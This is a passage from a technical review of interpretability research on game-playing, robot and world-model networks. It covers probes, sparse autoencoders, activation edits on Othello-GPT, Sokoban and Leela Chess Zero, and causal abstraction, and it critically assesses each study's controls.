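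They took some concepts, such as king safety, from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and wrote another 116 themselves. For each concept, they trained probes on all 20 blocks of the network at many points in its training, using up to 100,000 positions from human games. Each block has 16,384 activations, so they added a penalty that pushed most of a probe's weights to zero. They also trained probes on the network's input and on random targets.

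Many concepts started getting easier to decode around training step 32,000 of one million, when AlphaZero's opening play was also changing quickly. Probes for Stockfish's overall evaluation did very badly at first, but by step 64,000 they reached an *R*² above 0.75 from the tenth block. A second training run gave similar results.

At every stage of training, probes could predict from the network's activations how many pieces a player had. Control probes could predict this from the input too, so the result is not evidence that the network learned to count pieces. Other concepts were much easier to decode from the trained network than from the input.

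The most relevant of these concepts to the rule claim is whether the opponent is threatening checkmate on the next move, because that depends on how the pieces move. The probes for it became more accurate from block to block, and McGrath and colleagues infer that the network looks at least one move ahead, even without the search. This is suggestive, but the network might instead recognise arrangements of pieces that usually go with a mating threat. The researchers acknowledge that a probe can't distinguish a concept from something that reliably accompanies it, even when tested on new positions.

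Some concepts became harder to decode in later blocks. Probe accuracy for threats, for example, peaked early in the trained network and then dropped sharply, perhaps because later blocks had used the information and discarded it, or had encoded it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Probing only the last block could have missed the threat information.

The researchers also examined the positions where a probe's prediction of Stockfish's evaluation was furthest off. In all 12 where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish relies on its search to work out the rest of an exchange, so its evaluation of a position halfway through one can leave out the coming capture. AlphaZero's network seems to have taken that capture into account.

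### Two learned simulators

IRIS and DIAMOND are *world models*, networks that learn to predict the next frame of a game so that an agent can practise on the predictions. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 symbols and predicts the next symbols with a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. DIAMOND produces frames by gradually removing noise from an image. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed both models on Breakout and Pong, using the Atari memory labels.

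The table gives the best *R*² that a linear probe reached on any layer for Breakout.

| What the probe used | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.9989 | 0.9998 |
| Untrained model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.9994 | 1.0000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |

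The near-perfect results for the paddle and score are very weak evidence of learning, because a probe on the raw pixels did just as well. Probes recovered the ball's position from the models but not from the pixels, so it counts as learned by Li and colleagues' definition, which requires that no equally simple function of the raw input yield it.

But the controls look weaker than they should be. A probe that ignored its input and guessed the average would score about 0, so a score of −1.31 suggests that the probe memorised its training examples. Memorising them would be easy, because a colour frame at IRIS's resolution contains 12,288 numbers and each probe had only about 8,000 training frames. The untrained model did badly even on the paddle, whose position is obvious from the pixels, whereas Anand and colleagues' untrained network did fairly well on Breakout. A stronger penalty on large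 weights might have made both controls harder to beat.

In IRIS, probes recover the ball's horizontal position almost as well before the transformer (*R*² = 0.83, from the part that compresses the frame) as after it (0.85). Zhang suggests that the transformer mainly models how things change over time, which probes on single frames can't fully test. In DIAMOND, a stronger probe was sometimes needed. On one late layer, a linear probe for the ball scored −0.27, while a probe with hidden layers scored 0.91.

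Zhang also edited IRIS's activations *h* by adding a multiple of the probe's own weights, scaled to length 1:

*h*′ = *h* + α*ŵ*

IRIS's predictions changed more as the shift α grew in either direction, with a correlation of about 0.97 for the ball and the paddle. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations.

That conclusion is too strong, because the experiment measured only how much the predictions changed, not whether they changed correctly. If the edit moves the ball in IRIS's representation, the predicted frame should show the ball further to the right, with the paddle and bricks where they were. A large enough shift in almost any direction might disturb the predictions, and Zhang reports no comparison with random shifts of the same size. The edits to the CoinRun agent were more convincing because removing the "saw" feature made the agent die from saws in particular. Experimenters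 have also used edits to test for specific changes after probing for the board in Othello and for plans in the puzzle game Sokoban.

### Robot policies

A *vision-language-action model* is a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. One such model, OpenVLA, learned from nearly a million robot demonstrations. In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on all 33 layers of OpenVLA to detect relations such as "the bowl is on the plate" and facts about the action, such as whether the robot had grasped the bowl. They used activations recorded while the model performed ten simulated tasks, and held out whole episodes for testing.

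Accuracy was above 90% on most layers, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because Lu and colleagues kept any label that was true between 1% and 99% of the time and didn't balance the examples. For a relation that is true 2% of the time, a probe that always outputs "no" is right 98% of the time. The researchers also point out that only two bowls changed places between tasks and the destination was always the plate, which made the labels much easier to predict. They didn't train a probe on the camera images for comparison.

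In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) looked for something closer to a rule. Their probes used OpenVLA's activations to predict how its encoding of the scene would change over the next 1 to 30 steps. They did better than probes that used only the encoding of the current scene. All 123 probes with a positive *R*² passed a test against shuffled labels. The researchers conclude that OpenVLA has an internal world model.

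A simpler explanation is that OpenVLA's activations have to encode the movement it is about to make, and that movement largely determines how the scene will change. If the activations encode "move the arm left", a probe can learn that the arm will soon appear further left, even if nothing in OpenVLA represents this consequence. A probe could do the same with the reflex version of the key network. A fairer control would give the baseline probe the chosen action as well as the scene.

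Even information that a probe can read easily may have little effect on what a robot does. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave robot policies a familiar scene but asked for a different object in it. In simulation, the policy π0.5 went for the newly requested object in 13% of trials and the original one in 86.5%. Three other policies went for the original object at least 96% of the time. Yet linear probes accurately recovered the object named in the new instruction. This is unsurprising, since the name was in the input, but it rules out the explanation that the policies lost the instruction during processing. They seem to have learned to infer the task from the scene, because each scene nearly always came with the same task in training.

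Probe scores can still be useful for choosing between networks. In *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance*, Dong and Tokmakov (2026) probed networks that process images for robots. Policies built on these networks tended to perform better when the state of the scene was easier to decode. This is a correlation across networks, so it doesn't establish that any one policy uses the information a probe can decode from it.

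### Testing for a class

None of these results shows that a network represents a class of objects, because the ball was the same in every Breakout frame and the bowls were the same in every OpenVLA episode. To test for this, researchers need to train a probe on some members of the class and test it on others.

In the key game, researchers would train a probe for "the agent has a key" on levels with round keys and test it on levels with square and star-shaped ones. If it scores 98% on new levels with round keys and about the same on the other shapes, the network probably represents having a key in the same way for all three. If its score falls to 50% on the other shapes, the network may represent each shape separately, but the probe may also have learned something specific to round keys. Training on two shapes, testing on the third, and repeating this for each shape would make the second explanation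 less likely.

The controls have to use the same split. If all the keys are yellow, a probe on the raw pixels could generalize from round keys to square ones by counting yellow pixels, and we would learn nothing about the network from its success.

*Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (Xu, 2026) tested seven vision-language-action models in this way. The probes predicted properties such as weight, material and category for objects like apples and mugs, with 20% of the objects held out for testing. For weight, the probes predicted which of two held-out objects was heavier. Using the activations for the object's name, they were right about 69% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

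The models encode some information about weight that extends to new objects, but they probably didn't learn it by lifting things. Each model was built from an earlier one trained on images and text, and probes for weight did 8 percentage points better on those earlier models. Training on robot data made weight harder to read from the object's name, though slightly easier to read from the image.

Xu then made objects heavier to see whether the robots would adapt. For example, a carton of milk went from 31.7 to 308.9 grams, and the instruction called it "full". People lift heavier objects more slowly, but most of the policies gave much the same commands as before. One policy, SmolVLA, did lift the full cartons more slowly, but it also slowed down when the instruction called them "empty". Two others lifted mugs and bowls *faster* when these were visibly full. Xu suggests that the demonstrations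 rarely gave the policies a reason to lift different objects differently. The probe found a property that carried over to new objects, but the policies didn't use it sensibly.

### Features without labels

Probes can find only what researchers think to look for. *Sparse autoencoders* let researchers search for features without choosing them in advance. This is hard to do by looking at single activations because, as *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains, a robot policy represents far more quantities than a layer has activations, so each activation mixes parts of many.

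A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to copy the first network's activations. Its encoder turns the activations *h* into a longer list of numbers *z*, and its decoder uses *z* to produce a copy *ĥ*. Training minimises

‖*ĥ* − *h*‖² + β Σ|*z*ⱼ|

The first term penalises an inaccurate copy. The second penalises every nonzero number in *z*, so only a few are active at a time. Each position in *z* is called a feature, and researchers work out what it might represent by looking at when it is active.

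Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this method to an agent that has to discover a rule. In the Game of Hidden Rules, the agent sees a board of nine coloured shapes and puts them into four buckets one at a time. The game accepts or rejects each move according to a rule it never reveals. In this study, each episode used one of two rules:

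| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

No shape goes into the same bucket under both rules, so a single move reveals which rule is in force. After training, the researchers froze the agent's weights, so it could adapt only from its record of recent moves and results. In one example, rule 1 was in force, but the agent first put a triangle in bucket 2, as rule 2 requires. When the game rejected this, it put a triangle in bucket 3 and then followed rule 1. When rule 2 was in force, its first guess was right and it kept following that rule. The paper illustrates this *probe-and-switch* behaviour with examples, but doesn't report how often it occurred.

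The researchers then looked for features that matched the shape or bucket the agent chose. A feature's *precision* for a concept is how often the concept applies when the feature is active. For each concept, they grouped all features with a precision of at least 0.8. The group's *recall* is how often at least one of its features is active when the concept applies.

| Concepts | Recall | Precision of the whole group |
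|---|---|---|
| Four shapes | 0.785 | 0.722 |
| Four buckets | 1.000 | 0.513 |

A group of features can be less precise than any of its members when their correct activations overlap and their mistakes don't. Suppose two features are each active on 100 moves and right on the same 80, but wrong on a different 20. Together they are active on 120 moves and right on 80, a precision of 0.67. The bucket groups had perfect recall, but when any feature in a group was active, the agent chose that bucket only about half the time. Perfect recall is easy to get if a group is active often enough, and the groups could be drawn from thousands of autoencoder features.

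These concepts also describe the agent's own choices. The activations came from the points where the agent selects an object and a bucket, so they have to contain information about that selection. The autoencoder's training also included a third term that rewarded it for predicting the agent's action scores. A match between some features and the chosen bucket was therefore likely. Tan and colleagues report no internal edits, so the study doesn't show whether the agent uses these features.

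A single feature for "rule 1 is in force" would be much more interesting, and researchers could look for one with the test for classes. They would train a probe to predict the rule from moves with circles and stars, then score it on squares and triangles, leaving out each episode's first move. A probe that had only learned which buckets go with which rule would do badly, because bucket 0 goes with rule 1 and bucket 3 with rule 2 for circles and stars, but the reverse is true for squares and triangles.

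The agent's habits create another shortcut. If the agent usually tries rule 2 first, a rejected move nearly always means that rule 1 is in force, so a probe could succeed just by detecting a rejection. To prevent this, the experimenters could choose the first move themselves and follow rule 1 in half the episodes. A probe that still predicted the rule for squares and triangles would be good evidence that the agent represents the rule itself, independently of shape.

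## Editing an agent's internal state

Researchers edit an agent's internal state to test whether the agent uses the information that a probe finds there. If it does, replacing the record of a fact with a false one should make the agent act as if the false one were true.

### Two kinds of edit

The simplest edit adds a probe's direction to the activations, as Zhang did with IRIS:

*h*′ = *h* + α*ŵ*

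If the probe predicts whether the agent has the key, the weighted sum *ŵ*·*h* measures how strongly the activations indicate "has the key". Because *ŵ* has length 1, the edit raises this sum by α. It leaves the part of *h* perpendicular to *ŵ* unchanged.

The other kind of edit swaps activations. The experimenter runs the network on a second input *x*′, copies one part *c* of its activations, and pastes them into the run on the original input *x*:

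*h*_*c*(*x*) ← *h*_*c*(*x*′)

The later layers then compute as usual. Researchers call this activation patching or an interchange intervention. In the key game, *x* could be a run where the agent reaches the door without a key, and *x*′ a run where it reaches the same square with one. A swap needs no probe, but it copies everything in part *c* that differs between the two runs. The runs should therefore differ as little as possible.

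### What makes an edit convincing

The most important control is to predict the specific change in behavior that an edit should cause. In *Prism*, Pravetz (2026) sorted a Go agent's activations into 64 groups and trained a policy whose only input was the group's number. Overriding that number changed the chosen move 69.4% of the time. But with no other input, the policy's moves could hardly have depended on anything else, and the test didn't check whether the new move suited the new group.

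A drop in performance after an edit can also have more than one explanation. In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, Li and Liu (2025) trained an agent that reached the goal in 96% of unfamiliar mazes. When they disturbed the activations most closely related to its paths, its routes became twice as long and its success rate halved. The disturbance would harm an agent with an internal map, but it would also harm one with a large collection of reflexes. The edits to IRIS had the same weakness.

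The size of an edit matters too. Suppose *ŵ*·*h* is about −2 in ordinary play without the key and about 2 with it. Setting α to 4 moves it from one normal value to the other. Setting α to 40 produces a value of 38, which never occurred in training, so the later layers' response may have nothing to do with keys. Experimenters should therefore try a range of sizes and report whether the predicted behaviour appears while *ŵ*·*h* is within its normal range.

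To rule out general disturbance, researchers can add a random direction of the same length. This control is weak in a wide layer. In a layer of 512 activations, a random direction typically overlaps with *ŵ* by only about 1/√512 ≈ 0.04, so a random edit of length 4 moves the "has the key" value by less than 0.2. A stricter control would add the direction for another fact that the network uses, such as "the door is open".

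### The right behaviour for the wrong reason

Even an edit of normal size can create a combination of internal values that never occurs in play. If the key network also kept an inventory count, switching on its key flag would indicate that the agent had a key while the count still indicated an empty inventory. The agent might then behave oddly, even though it normally uses both records correctly.

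An edit can also work through a path that the network doesn't normally use. Imagine two units in a network that decides when to go to the door by counting its steps. Unit A is 1 when the agent has the key and 0 when it doesn't, but no later layer reads it. Unit B is always 0 in ordinary play, but if it ever became positive, it would send the agent to the door. Now take the direction that points equally along both units, *v* = (1, 1)/√2. A probe along *v* predicts perfectly whether the agent has the key, because A does. Its value is 0 without the key and 1/√2 with it. An experimenter who writes in the second value during a run without the key gets

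(A, B) = (0, 0) + (1/√2)*v* = (0.5, 0.5)

Unit B is now positive and the agent goes to the door, as predicted. The experimenter would wrongly conclude that the agent uses its record of the key. Setting A alone to 1 would reveal the mistake, because the agent's behavior would not change. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found that swaps along a chosen direction can mislead researchers in this way in real language models.

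### Othello-GPT

The best-known edits are to a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves, without giving it a board or the rules. It had no reward for winning, so it isn't an agent in the usual sense. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves and another from about 110,000 championship games. The first version's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memory can't explain this, because the researchers also removed all games with one of the four possible opening moves from the training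 data, and the retrained network's error rate on games with that opening was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified 1.7%, compared with about 25% on an untrained network.

To change the colour of one disc, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations *x* until the probe *p* reported the altered board *B*′:

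*x*′ = *x* − α ∂*L*(*p*(*x*), *B*′)/∂*x*

*L* measures the mismatch between the probe's output and *B*′. They edited several layers in turn because later layers also draw on unedited activations from earlier moves. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the disc's original colour, and the change lasted only after they repeated the edit deeper in the network.

If the edit worked, the network's top *N* predictions should be exactly the *N* moves that are legal on the altered board. The researchers counted each illegal move in the top *N* as one error and each missing legal move as another. The network averaged 2.68 errors without the edit, because it still predicted moves for the real board, and 0.12 with it. Each illegal move in the top *N* displaces a legal one, so errors come in pairs, and the network must have made no errors in at least 94% of the 1,000 test cases.

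In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. As with the unreachable states in Amidar, the network couldn't have memorised the right answers for these boards. General disturbance is also a very unlikely explanation, because the edit usually had to change only one or two moves in the list and leave the rest alone.

### Mine and yours

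*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why linear probes had failed. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and it records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. Let *m* be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let *t* be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc's colour is *m* × *t*, with 1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe can add *m* and *t* but can't multiply them. A linear probe trained to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" got 99.6% of them right, compared with 75% when classifying by colour.

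Because the code was linear, the researchers could edit the agent's internal board by adding the probe's direction for a square at every layer. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction. The table gives the average number of errors.

| Edit | Without the edit | Earlier gradient method | Adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

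Editing too few layers had little effect, perhaps because later layers still had access to the original information or reversed the edit. But *MetaOthello* (2026), which used the same method on networks trained on several variants of Othello, warns that editing every layer "may over-intervene". It also did not fully optimise its scaling factor of 5. The predicted moves were accurate, which is some reassurance, since a network pushed far outside its normal range would be unlikely to list exactly the right ones.

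A probe may be able to recover much of the board even if the network has not computed which discs changed colour. This is a reasonable concern because *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes succeed even on a one-layer version of the network. To test this, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the probes with a baseline that had information about who played on each square and how long ago, but never changed a disc's colour. It concludes that the evidence for a world model is strongest in the "mine or yours" code.

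The evidence from Othello-GPT clearly supports the claims about information and use, but is more limited on classes. "Mine" covers discs of either colour, depending on whose turn it is, but each square has its own direction, so the network has no single code for a disc that applies to every square. In *MetaOthello*, directions from the standard game also worked about equally well for editing boards in one variant, even though the probes for the two games were only moderately similar.

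The claim about rules is harder to assess. The layers after the edit correctly turn boards into legal moves, so they contain tacit knowledge of which moves are legal, but that differs from representing how a move would change the board. Nanda and colleagues found a direction for "this disc has just changed colour", and subtracting it reduced errors from 1.69 to 0.49. But this direction records what the last move did rather than predicting the effect of a move that hasn't been made.

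### Boards or legal moves?

Othello-GPT is trained only to predict the next move, so it might keep track of legal moves without representing the board coherently. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows why good predictions of single moves can be misleading. In a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, played until the board is full, a program that ignores the board and picks one of the seven columns at random would make a legal move more than 99% of the time.

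They propose two stricter tests. In the *compression* test, the model should allow the same continuations after any two sequences of moves that lead to the same board. In the *distinction* test, it should allow different continuations after sequences that lead to different boards, even when the differences appear only several moves later. They applied both tests to the two original versions of Othello-GPT.

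| Training games | Compression, precision | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The researchers also replaced some of each network's moves with other legal ones as it played. When they replaced 10% of moves at random, 97% of the random-game network's games remained legal throughout, but only 5% of the championship network's did. Nonlinear probes had recovered over 90% of the championship network's squares, so a probe can evidently read most of a board from a network that doesn't treat identical boards alike. The random-game network, which Nanda and colleagues edited, did well on this test. It was trained on more games and more varied ones, so the comparison can't separate the effect of quantity from that of variety.

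The second objection also applies to networks trained on random games. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested how a trained network learns a new task. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network further on 100 examples, and looked at the labels it gave to other sequences. A network that organises games by their boards should give sequences the same label if they reach the same board, and often different labels if they reach different boards. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels and scored the results so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect.

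A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating equal boards alike, about the same as an untrained one. It scored 0.62 for telling different boards apart, compared with 0.84 for the untrained one. The trained network's score for telling different boards apart was 0.46 when they had the same legal moves and 0.63 when the legal moves also differed. All five kinds of network in the study showed this gap. The researchers conclude that the networks tend to group boards by their legal moves.

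Nanda and colleagues had already found something similar in Othello-GPT. From about the thirtieth move, the network often had the right list of legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. This differs from the usual account, described in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), in which the network first works out the board and then uses it to find legal moves. Near the end of a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler method may be enough. Editing the network's internal board still worked in the second half of the game, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network seems to use more than one method at once.

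The objection doesn't invalidate the evidence from the edits, though. Changing one disc can make a move legal in one position, make a different move illegal in another, and have no effect in a third. The edit adds a fixed direction for that disc, so the later layers must combine it with the rest of the board to get the legal moves right each time. A network that kept only a list of legal moves would have no direction that worked this way. The edits can't show whether the network uses discs that have no bearing on the next move, because the researchers scored only the next move.

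Further training also measures which patterns the network learns most readily from a little new data. Other results in the 2025 paper by Vafa and colleagues are more favourable to the board account. When transformers were trained to report which colour had more discs, one that had already learned Othello was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started untrained. The answer depends on the board and not just on the legal moves, so the earlier training must have made information about the board easier to use.

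Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and found that they all learned similar features of the board. They present this as much stronger evidence for an internal board. The result strengthens the claim that the networks contain information about the board, but it doesn't show what they do with it. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) reasonably concludes that edits to Othello-GPT's internal state support the claim that it learned a representation of the board and uses it to predict moves, but that calling this a "world model" adds no evidence of broader understanding.

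### An agent drawn to imaginary cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) edited a reward-trained agent from Langosco and colleagues' experiments on goal misgeneralisation. In training, the agent had to reach cheese that was always near the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top right.

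Each channel in the network's convolutional layers is a grid of activations that roughly matches the layout of the maze. The researchers found eleven channels that tracked the cheese. When they raised the activation in one of these channels away from the cheese's position, the agent tended to head for the corresponding part of the maze, although nothing was there. Their control over the agent was only partial, and it was harder to steer to some places than others. One reason may be that several channels carried the same information, so editing one left the others tracking the real cheese.

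Damage wouldn't produce this specific behaviour, so the result supports the information and use claims. The label is less certain, because the edit would have the same effect if the channel meant "go here" rather than "the cheese is here". The experiment can't test the other two claims, because it has only one kind of object to find and no rule connecting that object to anything else.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

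In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned to play without a built-in model of the game. Its network has three recurrent layers, which carry activations over from one moment to the next. Before each move, the network runs through these layers three times, and each run is called a *tick*. Every layer has 32 activations for each square of the 8-by-8 grid.

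Earlier work by Guez and colleagues, and by Taufeeque and colleagues, had found that agents of this type do better when they have extra time before moving. That looks like planning, but other mechanisms could produce it. Bush and colleagues therefore looked for a plan inside the network. They trained linear probes to predict two facts about every square:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, if it ever does
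- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if it ever does

Each probe used only the 32 activations for the square it was predicting and did far better than a probe on the visible board. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

The researchers then watched these routes change from tick to tick. Some grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and several could grow at once. In selected examples, a route ran into an obstacle and the network replaced it with a longer one, or assigned a box to a different target. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the probes' predictions of its later moves became steadily more accurate over the 15 extra ticks, on average across 1,000 episodes.

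The researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a slightly longer one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the direction for the desired move to one square at the start of the long route. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They tried to redirect the agent's own path in one set of 200 levels and the path of a box in another 200. The random directions had about the same length as the probe's.

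| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe | Agent's path, random | Box's path, probe | Box's path, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random directions worked surprisingly often on the agent's path, and their success rate had a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points across five attempts. Each layer has only 32 activations per square, so a random direction overlaps with the right one more than it would in a wide network. The random edits also changed the same squares as the real edits, and any disturbance on the short route might make the agent avoid it. The results for boxes at layer 3 are the most informative because random edits there almost never worked.

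After an edit, the probes showed a new plan along the whole long route, including squares the researchers hadn't edited. At least in the examples they show, the network seems to have completed the plan itself, which makes it less likely that the edit simply forced a single move.

There is therefore strong evidence that the agent uses these representations. The same directions work for every box on every square, but this is weaker evidence that the agent represents boxes as a class, because a convolutional network applies the same weights everywhere and much of that generality comes from its design. The evidence that the agent has learned causal rules is stronger than it is for Othello-GPT, because the agent's activations predict how its future actions will affect the boxes. But the agent could predict that it will push a box left by remembering which pushes usually work, without representing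 what a push does.

### How the network extends a plan

Taufeeque and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, looked for the answer in the weights of a similar Sokoban network. They found that particular channels hold the plan. For instance, a high activation at a position in the "left" channel means that a box there will move left. The kernels that connect these channels, small grids of weights through which one position influences its neighbours, are shifted in the direction of the push. If the plan is to push a box left from one square, the kernel extends the plan to the square on the left, where the box will end up.

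In the same weights, some kernels extend a plan forward from a box and others extend it backward from a target, so routes grow from both ends. An obstacle produces negative activations, which spread back along the route and erase its last few steps, so an alternative can replace it.

This is the best evidence so far that an agent trained without a model has learned part of a rule. The kernels encode how each action changes a position, and the network uses that information to build plans. A direct test would be to alter the kernel for "left" so that it extends plans two squares instead of one. If the kernel does what the researchers think, the agent should then plan routes that would work only in a game where boxes slide.

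Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a Sokoban agent with no recurrent layers and in an agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment. Bad moves in Sokoban have severe consequences, and the grid of activations in their agent matches the grid of the game. Both features may make an agent more likely to form plans that probes can read.

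### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that, like AlphaZero, combines a neural network with a search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the network looks ahead to future moves when the search is switched off. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares.

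They chose 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. Each had one winning first move, followed by the opponent's reply and a third move by the first player. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered board that changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle while swapping in activations from the altered board, one square and one layer at a time.

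They measured the effect in log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability Leela gives to the correct first move. In layer 10, swapping the activations on the square where the *third* move would land reduced the log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the first move's square and the altered one, the most influential other square in each puzzle reduced the log odds by an average of only 0.55, enough to lower 50% to 37%.

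The network also has to get this information to the first move. An attention head is a component that copies information between squares, using a weight for each pair of squares. Jenner and colleagues took one head in layer 12 and set to zero only the weight that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's. This reduced the log odds by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

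Other heads match the way particular pieces move. The researchers identified 22 heads that attend to squares a knight's move away, 27 that do the same for bishops and 29 for rooks. They then stopped the heads for the piece making the third move from carrying information out of the square where it would land. They interpret the effect as a sign that Leela uses these heads to compute the piece's possible next moves. These heads bear on the claims about both classes and rules, because one head can serve any knight and its weights match how knights move.

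Most of this evidence comes from making the correct move less likely, so it is less direct than the Sokoban edits, which produced an alternative the researchers chose. It does have a good control, because the same kind of swap on other squares had much less effect. The results apply only to difficult puzzles that Leela solves. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply captures on the square where the first move landed, and the effects were weaker in the rest. Swaps on the square of the opponent's reply had little effect, which is odd for a network that looks ahead one move at a time. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may usually be obvious.

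*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found effects from the fifth and even the seventh move, though a probe for the seventh was not very accurate. The head in layer 12 mattered much more in puzzles where the opponent captures the piece that has just moved than in others. When there were two good lines of play, disrupting the squares for one often made Leela choose the other. This result comes closer to testing a specific prediction, since general damage should make Leela choose bad moves as well.

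Leela can represent the right continuation and still play the wrong move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the swaps on "forgotten" puzzles, where Leela favours the right move partway through its layers but its final output favours another. It concludes that the look-ahead still operates in these puzzles but is overridden by preferences learned in training.

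## Testing whether a network implements a given causal model

The edits to Othello-GPT and the Sokoban agent changed one kind of fact at a time, such as the owner of a disc. A researcher may instead have a complete hypothesis about how a network reaches its output, including which variables it computes and how each depends on the others. Researchers can test such a hypothesis using *causal abstraction*, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a complicated one.

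*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the idea with addition. Suppose a network takes three numbers and outputs their sum, and the hypothesis is that it adds the first two and then adds the third. If so, some group of activations should hold the partial sum. An experimenter runs the network on (1, 2, 3), but replaces that group's values with those from a run on (4, 5, 6). The network should then output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Its normal outputs for these inputs are 6 and 15, so 12 would be good evidence that the group holds the partial sum.

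### The definition

Let *M* be the causal model and *N* the network. An *alignment* assigns a group of activations to each variable in *M*, along with a function τ that converts those activations into a value of the variable. *M* is an abstraction of *N* under that alignment if

τ(*N*(*x*; *i*)) = *M*(τ(*x*); τ(*i*))

for every input *x* and every edit *i* that the alignment can translate. On the left, the experimenter edits the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, the experimenter translates the input and the edit first, then runs the causal model. Both sides must give the same answer.

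*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) shows that every alignment combines three operations: ignoring some of the network's variables, merging others into groups, and treating different values as the same. For the key network, an experimenter might ignore most of the activations, group the dozen that make up the flag, and treat any total above a threshold as "has the key".

Nobody can test every possible edit, so researchers usually use interchange interventions, which swap in a group of activations *c* from a run on a second input. They call the original input the *base*, *b*, and the second input the *source*, *s*. In the causal model, they set the matching variable *X* to its value on *s*. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the fraction of the *n* tested pairs on which the two outputs agree:

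IIA = (1/*n*) Σ 1{τ(*N*(*b*; *c* ← *s*)) = *M*(*b*; *X* ← *s*)}

The term 1{…} is 1 when the equation inside holds and 0 otherwise.

This test is much more selective than probing. In the 2021 study, Geiger and colleagues examined a language model that judged whether one sentence followed from another. Probes detected information about a relation between two phrases at nearly every location tested, but swaps had the predicted effect at only a few.

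### Swapping "holds key" between two boards

A causal model of the key network needs three variables: *H*, which is 1 if the agent has a key and 0 if not, and the directions of the key and the door, *K* and *D*. The agent's move is

move = *D* if *H* = 1, and *K* if *H* = 0

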